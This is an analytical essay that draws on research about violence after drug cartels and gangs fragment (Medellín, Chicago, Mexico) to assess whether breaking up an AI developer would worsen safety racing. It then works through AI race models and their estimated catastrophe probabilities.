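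Medellín's homicide rate fell from 180 per 100,000 in 2002 to 34 in 2007. Residents called the period *Donbernabilidad*, which the research organization InSight Crime explains as a pun on the Spanish word for governability. The city's leaders credited their own policies instead, and the government had also defeated the guerrilla militias in the city's poor districts and disarmed a large paramilitary force. Killings were falling across Colombia too, from about 66 per 100,000 in 2000 to 36 in 2008. Medellín's rate fell much faster than the country's, but that alone doesn't show how much of the difference Don Berna caused.

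The government arrested Don Berna in 2005, and the peace continued because he kept running his organization from prison. In May 2008 it extradited him to the United States, where he could no longer give orders. Two of his subordinates, known as Sebastián and Valenciano, then fought to succeed him. By October, murders had risen more than 27 percent, according to Colombia Reports' *Murders, displaced rise within Medellín*.

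Sources disagree about when Medellín's homicide rate peaked. Blattman dates the peak of 94 homicides per 100,000 to 2008, but InSight Crime (2023) puts that year's rate at only 45.6. The peak probably came later, since *Homicides in Medellin this year already surpass 2008 levels* (Alsema, 2009) reported more than 1,050 murders by the end of July 2009. The rate was still 69.7 in 2011 and fell to 38.3 in 2013.

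In *Beheading a Hydra*, Haugan and Santos measured the effect of Don Berna's extradition by comparing how killings changed afterward in the parts of the city he had originally controlled and in the rest of the city. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they estimate that the extradition caused an average of 1.2 additional homicides a year within 250 meters of a school between 2009 and 2013. Homicides across the city doubled before returning to their earlier level.

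This is good evidence that the end of a criminal monopoly can start a war, but other things changed at the same time. Colombia extradited 13 other paramilitary leaders along with Don Berna, and Medellín's new mayor had ended the previous administration's tolerance of his rule. Haugan and Santos warn against concluding that every extradition of a gang leader will increase violence. They think the danger is greatest when the leader runs a highly consolidated organization.

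The war ended in 2013, but Medellín did not return to rule by one man. The larger organizations, by then in two loose alliances, made a pact not to take over one another's neighborhood gangs without permission. They also set up informal boards to settle disputes. By Blattman's figures, the homicide rate was 12 per 100,000 in 2023, about a third of its level in Don Berna's best year.

About 20 organizations have therefore kept a deeper and longer peace than the monopolist did. It helped that Don Berna had already established many of the rules they adopted, that four years of war had exhausted them, and that the authorities held many of their leaders in the same prison wings, where they could negotiate. Residents also pay for the peace, because the organizations sell drugs at close to monopoly prices and their gangs collect about 150,000 protection payments every week.

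### Chicago's gangs

Chicago's gangs have splintered since the 1990s, and killings did not follow the pattern found in the Mexican studies. In the 1980s and 1990s, the city had a handful of large gang alliances that called themselves nations. They kept order among their own members but fought one another, and the homicide rate stayed between 30 and 40 per 100,000. Prosecutors then imprisoned many of the nations' leaders. The city also demolished large public housing projects, which scattered gang members into their rivals' neighborhoods. The nations split into hundreds of small crews.

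According to Blattman, Chicago's homicide rate fell from more than 30 in 2000 to about 14 in 2015, then climbed back to the levels of the 1980s and 1990s by 2022. Many American cities followed a similar path, so the causes probably weren't specific to Chicago's gangs. Blattman concludes that fragmentation cannot be tied to either the fall or the rise. Hundreds of crews may kill fewer people than a few warring gang nations, but nobody has the authority to stop a feud between crews once it starts.

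Bruhn studied the same city block by block, using annual police maps of gang territory from 2004 to 2018. The maps show an average of 57 gangs a year. Bruhn matched each block that a gang had newly reached with a similar block, in a different police district, that had no new gang. After a gang arrived, reported batteries (physical attacks) rose 6 percent and drug offenses rose 18.5 percent. Robberies fell 8 percent, perhaps because gangs protect their customers. Homicides on the block did not change, though larger areas showed some sign of an increase.

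The effects were larger where gangs faced more competition. Drug offenses rose more at the edge of a gang's territory than deep inside it. A second gang increased them more than the first had, and gangs that had splintered into many independent crews increased them more than cohesive gangs did. Batteries followed a similar but less certain pattern. In Los Angeles, Brantingham et al. (2012) found that 563 shootings between 13 rival gangs clustered along the borders between their territories.

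Bruhn treats the Chicago results as evidence against Buchanan's model, in which each additional gang should add less crime than the one before. The results still support Buchanan's practical conclusion, since crime was worse where more gangs competed, but the explanation seems to be different. A model of profit-seeking firms leaves out revenge, insults and the need to look tough. Blattman identifies these as leading causes of Chicago's shootings, and they become more common when hostile groups live close together.

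Bruhn's results are also compatible with the city's long decline in homicides, because a 6 percent increase in attacks on some blocks is small and other changes could easily outweigh it. One of these may have been the falling value of the drug trade. Dealers began selling by phone and delivering across the city, which made street corners less valuable, and selling drugs now pays about as much as low-wage legal work.

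In two Chicago cases, the effect of arresting a gang leader on violent crime depended on the gang. After police arrested the leader of the 22 Boys, its members temporarily abandoned their territory, rivals from neighboring areas attacked, and violent crime spiked for about a month. Violent crime did not change after police arrested a leader of the Latin Kings, and the gang carried on as before.

### Dominant groups that fell without a new war

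Pablo Escobar's Medellín Cartel is the clearest case of a dominant group whose fall did not increase killing. Medellín's homicide rate was 395.5 per 100,000 in 1991. Colombian forces killed Escobar in December 1993. According to InSight Crime, the rate was 323 that year, then fell to 285.5 in 1994, 242.4 in 1995 and 184.5 in 1997.

The rate had been falling by about 35 points a year before Escobar died and kept falling at a similar pace afterward, so his death may not have caused the decline, but it did not reverse it. Escobar had been waging war on the Colombian state since 1984, with bombings and assassinations, so his removal did not disrupt a peaceful period. Don Berna, who had joined an alliance of Escobar's enemies, took over much of the city's organized crime soon after Escobar's death, which limited the fight over the succession.

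A dominant group keeps killings low only if its leader wants them low. Medellín was at its most violent when Pablo Escobar, Colombia's most powerful trafficker, was based there.

Colombia's other major trafficking organization, the Cali Cartel, is a weaker example. Police captured its main leaders in 1995, and the country's homicide rate was still about 66 per 100,000 five years later. Guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army were fighting a civil war throughout that time, so the national figures don't isolate the effect of the arrests, and the case supports neither side.

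The American Mafia can't serve as evidence either without a separate count of killings among its members. Blattman classes it as a city-wide cartel, an association of criminal groups that coordinate to limit conflict and increase their joint profits. Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) in 1970 with the Mafia in mind, and prosecutors later used it to imprison many of the organization's leaders. No war like Medellín's followed. But Mafia members committed only a small share of the murders in American cities, so we can't tell from citywide homicide rates whether they killed one another more or less often after the trials.

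### The part that officials play

The peace in Medellín and São Paulo depended partly on the authorities. *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* (Snyder and Durán Martínez, 2009) offers a theory of why. In a state-sponsored protection racket, officials take a share of a criminal group's profits and in return ignore its business or enforce the law only against its rivals. The officials often also expect the group to avoid public violence, because visible killings bring pressure for a crackdown.

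Such a deal can last only if each side can keep its promises. The officials need enough power to make their threats credible, and enough time in office to build trust. The criminals need enough discipline to stop their own members from killing. The number of parties matters too:

| Arrangement | Who competes | Expected violence |
|---|---|---|
| One protector, one criminal group | Nobody | Low |
| One protector, several groups | Groups, for customers and for the protector's favor | Moderate |
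| Several protectors, one group | Officials, for the group's payments | Moderate |
| Several protectors, several groups | Both officials and groups | High |

The most peaceful arrangement is unstable. An official who deals with two criminal groups can threaten to favor whichever pays more, so officials prefer to deal with several groups. Criminal groups also prefer to deal with several officials, because they can then bargain down the price of protection.

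Snyder and Durán Martínez use the theory to explain Mexico's relative calm before the 1990s. The country had several trafficking groups but effectively one protector, the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which controlled every level of government. The party lost its first state governorship in 1989. The government then began moving or firing officials more often under anti-corruption reforms, and in 1996 the attorney general's office divided the country among three new offices, each responsible for a scattered set of states. Traffickers could no longer tell whom to bribe to get a shipment across the country. In 1997, the Gulf Cartel created its own paramilitary force.

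The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for its timing. It predicts that drug killings rose during the 1990s, but Mexico's overall homicide rate fell in that decade. Snyder and Durán Martínez point out that no separate count of drug-related killings exists for those years, so the prediction could still be right.

The theory does help explain why Medellín was much more violent under Escobar than under Don Berna, though each man dominated the city's drug trade. Snyder and Durán Martínez argue that Colombia in the 1980s and 1990s had too many competing politicians and too weak a central government for any lasting deal. Don Berna, by contrast, had the city government's tolerance for several years. Killings rose when both that tolerance and his own control ended in 2008, and it is hard to say which loss mattered more.

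### What separates the quiet cases from the violent ones

There are only a few of these cities, and in most of them several things changed at once. The following differences are therefore hypotheses:

- **Whether the group had been keeping the peace.** Don Berna had, and killings rose after he left. Escobar and Chicago's gang nations had been at war, so their fall removed a cause of violence as well as a source of order.
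- **Whether somebody can still punish unauthorized killing.** Don Berna's arrest in 2005 did not end the peace, because he kept control from prison. After 2013, Medellín's organizations enforced rules jointly without a single leader.
- **Whether rivals are close enough to attack.** The 22 Boys lost ground to gangs next door. Biderman and colleagues note that in Dell's Mexican data, too, violence followed a crackdown only where a rival group controlled the neighboring drug traffic.
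- **How much the winner can take.** In Rio de Janeiro, three gangs fight over territory where each runs both wholesale and street sales, so a successful attacker gains the whole business. An attacker in São Paulo would gain only street dealers, unless it could also defeat the PCC inside the prisons.
- **Whether officials act consistently.** Criminals have more reason to hold back when one authority can reward restraint and punish violence for years than when its policy changes with each new mayor.

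## Why fragmentation leads to fighting, and what carries over to AI developers

Killings rise after a leader's removal only if someone who did not gain from fighting before now does. Calderón and colleagues list four ways this can happen: members may fight to succeed the leader, rivals may attack the weakened group, local cells may escape control, or the group may attack the state. They had too little data to test the last of these, and a company facing a breakup would fight the government in court anyway. Research on conflict suggests that leaders who expect to be arrested soon may also have less reason to keep the peace, and that groups that cannot judge each other's strength may find it harder to strike a deal.

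That leaves five mechanisms that could have a counterpart at a divided AI developer.

### Fights over the succession

A succession fight starts when the top position becomes vacant and several people could fill it. Calderón and colleagues argue that cartels have many possible successors because most members join for the money. The fight continues until one candidate can make the others obey. In Esberg's article for the Modern War Institute, a high-ranking officer recalls that after one powerful group lost its leaders, "nobody accepted the other's leadership" and former allies turned on each other.

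The fight stops when one candidate wins or when the candidates divide the territory and accept the division. The Jalisco cartel may have done some of both since soldiers killed El Mencho in February 2026. In March, García-Ponce (2026), in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*, pointed out that the cartel worked like a network of regional franchises, whose bosses might prefer keeping their own territory to fighting for the whole. In October, a security council coordinated by the US State Department reported that the cartel had avoided a large internal war, partly because of these regional structures, according to Alcántara Contreras (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?*

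It is less clear who leads the cartel now. The US government names El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, but Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, suggest the cartel may have other plans. In June, Mexico's security minister ruled out runaway violence and said the cartel had kept its regional leaders, as Corona (2026) reported in *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*. According to Alcántara Contreras, the minister also said the cartel was dividing into regional factions. If so, it is fragmenting without a general war.

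Eight months of this is better evidence than the few days of calm in February. But according to the US assessment reported in El Economista's *Muerte del Mencho no afectó operación regional del CJNG* (2026), the lack of large offensives may instead mean that the authorities have partly reduced the cartel's capacity to fight.

At an AI developer, the counterpart would be a dispute over which successor company gets the best researchers, the computing contracts and the rights to the models. Before the court decides, the heads of two divisions might each rush out a release to show that their division deserves the larger share of the chips. A final court order would settle who owns the contracts and models, but it could not make researchers stay.

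OpenAI had a similar leadership dispute in November 2023. Its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The dispute ended quickly because nearly everyone backed the same person. A horizontal split would create two permanent leaderships, but each would have its own company, so neither would have to defeat the other to keep its position. A breakup therefore resembles a cartel's succession fight fairly closely while the case is pending, but only weakly once the court has divided the company.

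### Attacks by rivals

When the government arrests a cartel's leader, that cartel becomes easier for its rivals to attack. Calderón and colleagues expect the attacks to concentrate on strategic places such as ports, because whoever controls one can also tax other groups' shipments.

The weakened cartel could offer some territory in exchange for peace, but this would weaken it further, and no court could stop the rival from returning to demand more. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can keep a war going even when both sides would prefer a settlement. The attacks stop when the weakened group recovers, when a rival has taken what it wanted, or when somebody deters further attacks.

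Sometimes a new dominant group emerges. The Jalisco cartel grew out of the Milenio Cartel after a series of killings, arrests and internal splits, according to InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026). Removing one generation of leaders helped create an organization that the government was still fighting 16 years later.

In the AI market, competitors would hire the divided company's staff and release products while its customers were unsure which successor to rely on. Suppose a court divides OpenAI, and for six months large customers don't know which half will maintain the service they use. Google might bring its next release forward by two months to win them over, and skip some tests to do so. It would gain more from the early release if customers who switched tended to stay for years.

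If OpenAI were broken up, Google would have an incentive to take advantage, similar to that of a cartel whose rival is weakened, but the effect on safety could be good or bad. A cartel has to attack to profit from a neighbor's weakness, but a company can benefit just by continuing as before. Google could also hire OpenAI's researchers without skipping any tests. If both halves of OpenAI fell behind, Google would have a longer lead and could do more testing.

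### Loss of control over local cells

Local bosses rank below a cartel's lieutenants and run semi-independent cells. The cells move drugs through their area, deal with the local police and frighten off competitors. Smuggling over long distances requires all of them to cooperate. When the chain of command breaks, a cell may find it easier to earn money alone, through extortion and kidnapping. Calderón and colleagues cite a case study by Jones of the Arellano Félix organization in Tijuana, where both crimes apparently increased after the government arrested its leaders.

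Fragmentation can lead to fighting only if the leaders had been holding the cells back. The fighting continues as long as the cells can earn enough without the larger network, and it ends when a new boss or the police restore control.

The nearest counterpart at an AI developer is the loss of a central safety team that tests every model before release. After a split, one successor might get most of the experienced testers, or each might get a team too small for the work. Product managers who used to need the team's approval might then work where nobody has the knowledge or authority to refuse. Products would become less safe even if the successors ignored their rivals, so the breakup itself would cause this danger, not racing.

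The effect of a split here depends on how much power the safety team had before it. If the team could block a release, losing it would be like a cartel losing a boss who kept its cells in line. If it could only give advice that managers often ignored, the split would remove little control. The damage would also be easier to prevent than in a cartel, because a court could order each successor to keep a safety team of a certain size, and both could use copies of the same tests.

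### Shorter time horizons

Criminal groups sometimes share a market peacefully because each expects to lose more from a long war than it could gain from a surprise attack. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how arresting leaders can upset this calculation.

In the model, n equally efficient cartels compete for smuggling routes that together yield a profit of Π in each period. Each cartel spends an amount g on gunmen and weapons, and its share of the routes equals its share of everyone's spending. Cartel i therefore earns

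πᵢ = Π × gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) − gᵢ

A cartel that spends more on fighting takes routes from other cartels but creates no new ones. If n cartels met only once to compete for a total profit of Π, each would spend Π(n − 1)/n² and keep a profit of Π/n². Two cartels would together waste half of the total profit on fighting, and four would waste three-quarters of it.

If none of them fought, each would keep Π/n. The danger is that a cartel could attack while the others were unarmed and take almost the whole Π for one period at very little cost. The others would respond by fighting in every later period, which would leave the attacker with Π/n² each time. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how much the leader cares about those later periods. Castillo and Kronick measure this with a discount factor, β = δp, where δ is the ordinary preference for money now over money later and p is the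 chance that the leader will still be in charge next period. Peace can last if

Π/n ≥ (1 − β)Π + βΠ/n², which simplifies to β ≥ n/(n + 1)

The first inequality compares the average profit from keeping the peace, on the left, with the average profit from breaking it, on the right. To keep the peace, two cartels need a patience (β) of at least 0.67, three need 0.75 and four need 0.80. Cartels need more patience when there are more of them because each has a smaller share to lose and more to seize. Castillo and Kronick warn that their results on the number of cartels depend more on the model's details than their main results do. If the cartels can punish an attacker more harshly, they can keep the peace with less patience.

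Suppose four cartels have δ = 0.95 and each leader has a 90 percent chance of staying in charge. Then β is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and they can keep the peace. If the government starts hunting leaders and the chance falls to 80 percent, β drops to 0.76, which is enough to keep the peace among three cartels but not four. Violence rises gradually as β falls. At 0.76, the four cartels could limit their spending on fighting to about 1 percent of what it would be without cooperation. At 0.5, the lowest they could sustain is 36 percent.

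A capture therefore ends a peaceful understanding only if it makes the surviving leaders much less confident about their own future. An arrest that everyone attributes to police luck would change little, and very patient leaders could keep the peace even if their own risk rose somewhat. But a capture may not be necessary. Castillo and Kronick suggest that publishing the list of Mexico's 37 most wanted traffickers could have been enough to make all of them more impatient.

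If they are right, violence should rise among cartels everywhere, even those that lost nobody. The studies of Mexican captures would tend to miss this increase because they compared affected places with unaffected ones, and it would occur in both.

The model also explains why large profits sometimes coexist with peace. A bigger Π raises the gains from peace and from attack in the same proportion, so peace holds as long as leaders are patient enough. Once peace breaks down, a bigger Π leads to more fighting. In Mexico, Trejo and Ley counted only 150 to 275 deaths a year from fighting between cartels from 1996 to 2003, although the cocaine trade was already very large. After 2006, each 1 percent fall in the cocaine supply, which pushed up prices, raised homicides by 0.12 to 0.16 percent in the municipalities most exposed to trafficking. Castillo and Kronick found no such effect before Calderón's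 campaign. This fits their account, but troops and mass arrests arrived at the same time, so it can't show that impatience caused the change.

Leaders stay impatient as long as they expect the government to target them. Castillo and Kronick find that the government can restore restraint by pursuing only the cartel that breaks the peace. Cracking down on every cartel whenever violence rises may make the violence worse, since seizing drugs from all of them can raise prices enough to increase total profits. They suggest that targeted threats may explain why a policing program in Rio de Janeiro reduced fighting between gangs in contested areas.

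Like a leader who fears arrest, a successor company that must raise billions of dollars within a year may focus on the short term, caring more about a release next month than about its reputation in five years. Managers at other AI developers might also focus on the short term if they expected the government to break up their companies next.

The counterpart among AI developers is weak today for two reasons. First, a company can outlast its chief executive, and its shareholders care about profits long after any one manager leaves. Second, and more importantly, impatience can only undo restraint that already exists. If developers already release models as soon as it is profitable, making them less patient would change little. The mechanism would matter much more if several developers were each holding back because they expected the others to do the same.

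Castillo and Kronick's model also leaves out what happens when the government splits a cartel, because it fixes the number of cartels and ignores succession wars. Their results do suggest that a horizontal split could lead to fighting even if no group becomes less patient, because the level of patience (β) that keeps three groups at peace may not be enough for four.

### Uncertainty about who is stronger

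Two groups can avoid a war by dividing territory roughly as a war would have divided it, but only if they roughly agree on each side's chance of winning. If the attacker puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and the defender puts its own at 60 percent, no division can satisfy both. A leader's removal makes such disagreements more likely, because outsiders don't know how many gunmen remain loyal or which officials the group can still bribe.

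Groups also have reasons to exaggerate their strength. García-Ponce counted reprisals by the Jalisco cartel in 20 states after El Mencho's death. According to Good Authority, the cartel also spread false information to make it look as though it had people everywhere, so rivals had to guess how much of its apparent reach was real. This uncertainty lasts as long as groups can hide their losses. It ends when enough fighting has shown who is stronger, or when someone both sides trust can tell them.

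Castillo and Kronick leave this mechanism out of their model because they doubt that it explains long drug wars. They mention a related problem among companies in legal markets, which Green and Porter described in 1984. Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high can see their own sales fall but can't see why, so one may wrongly suspect another of undercutting the agreed price and start a price war.

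AI developers could make the same mistake about safety. If a competitor releases a model two months earlier than expected, it may have found a faster training method or skipped its safety tests. A developer that assumes the tests were skipped might skip its own. Companies also keep their strongest models private, so each can overestimate how far ahead the others are. Of the five mechanisms, this one probably has the closest counterpart in AI, and it can operate without a breakup.

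A split might even reduce the uncertainty at first. At separation, the two successors would know more about each other's models, staff and methods than any other pair of competitors would. That knowledge would go out of date as each trained new models. Other developers would have a harder time judging what each half could do, unless the court case or outside testers made it public.

### Why it matters that the market survives

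Removing a leader seems to work better against terrorists than against drug traffickers, and the difference helps show which kind of organization an AI developer resembles. In an article for Good Authority, Phillips describes studies in which terrorist and guerrilla groups that lost their leaders fought shorter campaigns or were less likely to survive. One of these studies is probably *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012). According to Fair Observer's summary, groups that lost a leader were more likely to end, whether Price assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

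Johnston's study of insurgencies, which Calderón and colleagues describe, compared successful and failed attempts to remove leaders, a comparison that is missing for Mexico. After a successful attempt, insurgencies were more likely to end and insurgent attacks declined. Other researchers disagree. Jordan found in 2009 that removing leaders often prolonged the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved, and that bureaucratic groups were less likely to suffer from the loss. So the contrast between terrorists and criminals is a tendency with many exceptions.

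Phillips attributes the difference to what each kind of group depends on. A terrorist group may depend on a leader for momentum and public support, and can lose both when the leader dies. A drug cartel depends on customers, who still want drugs after the police arrest the seller, so Phillips expects new groups to replace it. Good Authority's 2026 article cites research by Brockett on Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala, where large trafficking organizations broke apart after losing their leaders, but trafficking either held steady or dipped and then recovered.

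An AI developer resembles the cartel in this respect. If a court divided OpenAI, businesses would still want to buy AI models, investors would still hope to profit from them, and most of the researchers would still know how to build them. A breakup might slow development for a while, but it would add another company competing for the same profits.

The resemblance is not complete, because some researchers join a company for its stated mission or to work with a particular person. If many of them left the field after a breakup, the whole industry might slow down, as a political movement can when it loses its leader. But competitors would offer them a lot of money to stay in the field, so most would probably move to another developer.

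### Differences that could break the comparison

Cartels usually fight over property. AI companies can sue one another instead, which removes most of that conflict. Lawsuits do much less to control speed. Unless a law or contract requires a company to test a model for six weeks, a competitor can't sue it for stopping after one. Courts therefore weaken the comparison between cartels and AI developers most for fights over succession, and least for impatience and uncertainty.

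**Advance notice.** A cartel usually loses its leader without warning, whereas a company would know about a breakup long before it happened. That gives the court time to arrange an orderly division, but the wait is also dangerous. Castillo Quintana argues in *What reduces drug-trafficking-related violence?* that legalizing a drug would reduce violence in the long run by lowering profits, but that the incentive to fight is highest between the government's announcement and the date legalization takes effect. Traffickers find it harder to share revenue peacefully when they know it is about to shrink.

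Managers of a company due to be broken up in 18 months might likewise rush to release a model while they can still collect the reward, leaving its problems to the successor companies. The parallel is imperfect because a breakup would not necessarily reduce the profits available to the industry.

A cartel that attacks a rival hopes to gain at the rival's expense, but a developer that skips safety tests increases a risk to everyone, including itself. Developers therefore have a reason for restraint that cartels lack, although each developer still ignores the part of the risk that falls on others.

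The shared risk also makes it harder to punish a company that breaks an informal agreement. In Castillo and Kronick's model, cartels keep the peace by threatening to fight whoever breaks it. A developer's threat to respond to a competitor's carelessness by becoming careless too might not be believable, because carrying it out would add to the danger the developer already faced. A race may therefore be easier to start than a gang war, but anger may do less to sustain it, since skipped tests are unlikely to set off anything like the revenge killings that keep gang feuds going in Chicago.

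Skipped tests are harder to detect than murders, so researchers might miss an increase in corner-cutting after a breakup, or blame the breakup for carelessness that predated it.

Castillo and Kronick assume that cartels notice when one of them breaks the peace, and the policy they find most effective requires the government to know which one did. If secrecy keeps competitors and regulators from knowing which AI developer cut corners, they can't single it out for punishment. In this respect, AI developers could find restraint harder to maintain than drug cartels do.

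### Conditions for the same result

Some of these conditions depend on how a court carries out the breakup, while others already hold or depend on the market.

| What helped fragmentation escalate among criminal groups | What would have to be true of AI | How likely it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Several people claimed the leadership, and none would accept another | Control of researchers, computing contracts or models stays in dispute | Likely while a case is pending, much less likely after a final order |
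| Rivals could take valuable territory cheaply and keep it | Competitors could win the divided company's customers by releasing sooner, and those customers would stay | Plausible, but depends on how easily customers can switch back |
| The lost leader had been restraining local cells | The undivided company had a safety team that could block releases, and the successors failed to replace it | Varies by company, and a court could prevent it |
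| Surviving leaders expected to lose power soon and stopped honoring a peaceful understanding | Developers had been holding back because others did, and investor pressure or fear of further breakups made them stop | Doubtful without existing restraint among developers |
| Groups could not judge one another's strength | Developers can't tell how capable a competitor's private models are or whether it skipped tests | Already partly true |
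| Customers still wanted the product after the leader was gone | Demand and investment continue after the split | Almost certain |
| The government punished every group or none, instead of the one that broke the peace | No regulator can identify and penalize the developer that cuts corners | Depends on what companies must disclose and who can inspect them |

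## How the number of developers and the gap between them affect safety

Several mathematical models of races between AI developers show how safety changes as the number of developers grows. Nobody has checked these models against a real breakup, so they can't prove what one would do. But they can show which assumptions make an extra rival dangerous, and we can then ask whether those assumptions fit a company that a court has split up.

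### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

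A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

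ε × se/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

More teams mean less safety because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win against more competitors.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to compete. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together, and the leader is less safe on average.

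The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ and e are both 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |

Adding a first rival increases the danger far more than adding a fourth, because a single team would have nobody to beat and so no reason to cut safety.

More teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

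Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage mergers. They say dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and the divided teams would have to forget each other's capabilities. The two halves of a broken-up company would still know each other's capabilities.

### Why two models disagree about extra rivals

A breakup creates no new chips or researchers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a similar case, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely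 to end in catastrophe.

They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety reverses once the number of firms passes the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of a breakup.

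Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion a year earlier. In this model, N developers each choose how loosely to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. A developer that chooses looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all developers, so when α is high, a small advantage usually decides the contest. Each developer loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth π.

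All the developers end up equally reckless. Anyone more careful than the most reckless developer would lose ground without making the world safer, since the most reckless one sets the risk. In a simple version where the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

With π = 0.1 and α = 30, this gives 42 percent for two developers, 39 percent for three and 35 percent for four. With α = 3, it gives 6.7, 6.1 and 5.2 percent. A lone developer would again take no risk. The risk is highest with two developers and falls slightly with each additional rival, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide a contest among many, while dying is just as bad for a developer however many others die too.

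In Castillo and Kronick's cartel model, adding rivals to a one-time contest likewise makes each cartel spend less on fighting but raises their total spending. The models of AI development disagree for a similar reason. In Polborn's model, the risk depends on the most reckless developer, who becomes slightly more careful as rivals enter. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues, the danger depends on how the whole industry divides its resources.

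Which model fits AI better depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If every developer's systems become uncontrollable at the same level of capability, a fourth developer adds little danger once the other three are near that level. But if disasters come from one company's mistake, such as botching a training run or letting its model weights be stolen, each additional company adds another chance for a mistake. Some of the danger surely comes from such mistakes, so I wouldn't rely on extra rivals to make developers more careful.

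Polborn's result also depends on no developer valuing winning more than avoiding catastrophe, and it describes the safest outcome that developers can sustain. Complete recklessness is always possible too, since no developer gains by being careful alone. How much the most reckless developer values winning also determines how every developer behaves. If a court split a company and the new managers of one half cared more about winning than anyone else in the industry, the whole industry would become more dangerous.

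Polborn suggests that the same model describes criminal gangs. Each gang gains from being more violent than its rivals, but too much violence could bring a police crackdown on all of them. Polborn does not test this parallel on data about gangs. The Mexican evidence gives little support to the idea that more rivals bring restraint, because killings rose as five or six large cartels lost leaders and splintered. However, the Mexican studies counted total killings, while the model is about how violent each gang is.

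### A worked example with up to four developers

Gan (2026) quantifies how hard each developer would race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step.

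A developer will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe and implies a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H). The hurdle is the smallest reduction in H that makes a month of delay worthwhile to a developer:

Hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1) × Π/(Π + NB)

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier income. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and B is the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins. The parameter κ measures how much a head start helps, with each month multiplying a developer's odds of beating a rival by exp(κ).

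The first term contains N because each developer bears only 1/N of the danger its speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The second term comes from the contest for the prize, since a developer that arrives earlier can take the leadership from any of its N − 1 rivals.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at three times B. A one-year head start then multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The results are:

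| Developers | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 0.50 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row uses Gan's figures for a common rule, a limit on research that binds every developer. The formula gives the same hurdle when N = 1, because a single developer bears all of the hazard it creates for the industry and has no rivals.

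Going from one developer to two adds 47 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Going from three to four adds only 6, partly because four developers already spend everything they can on capability, so they can't go any faster. On these numbers, splitting a true monopolist would be far more dangerous than splitting one of today's three leading companies.

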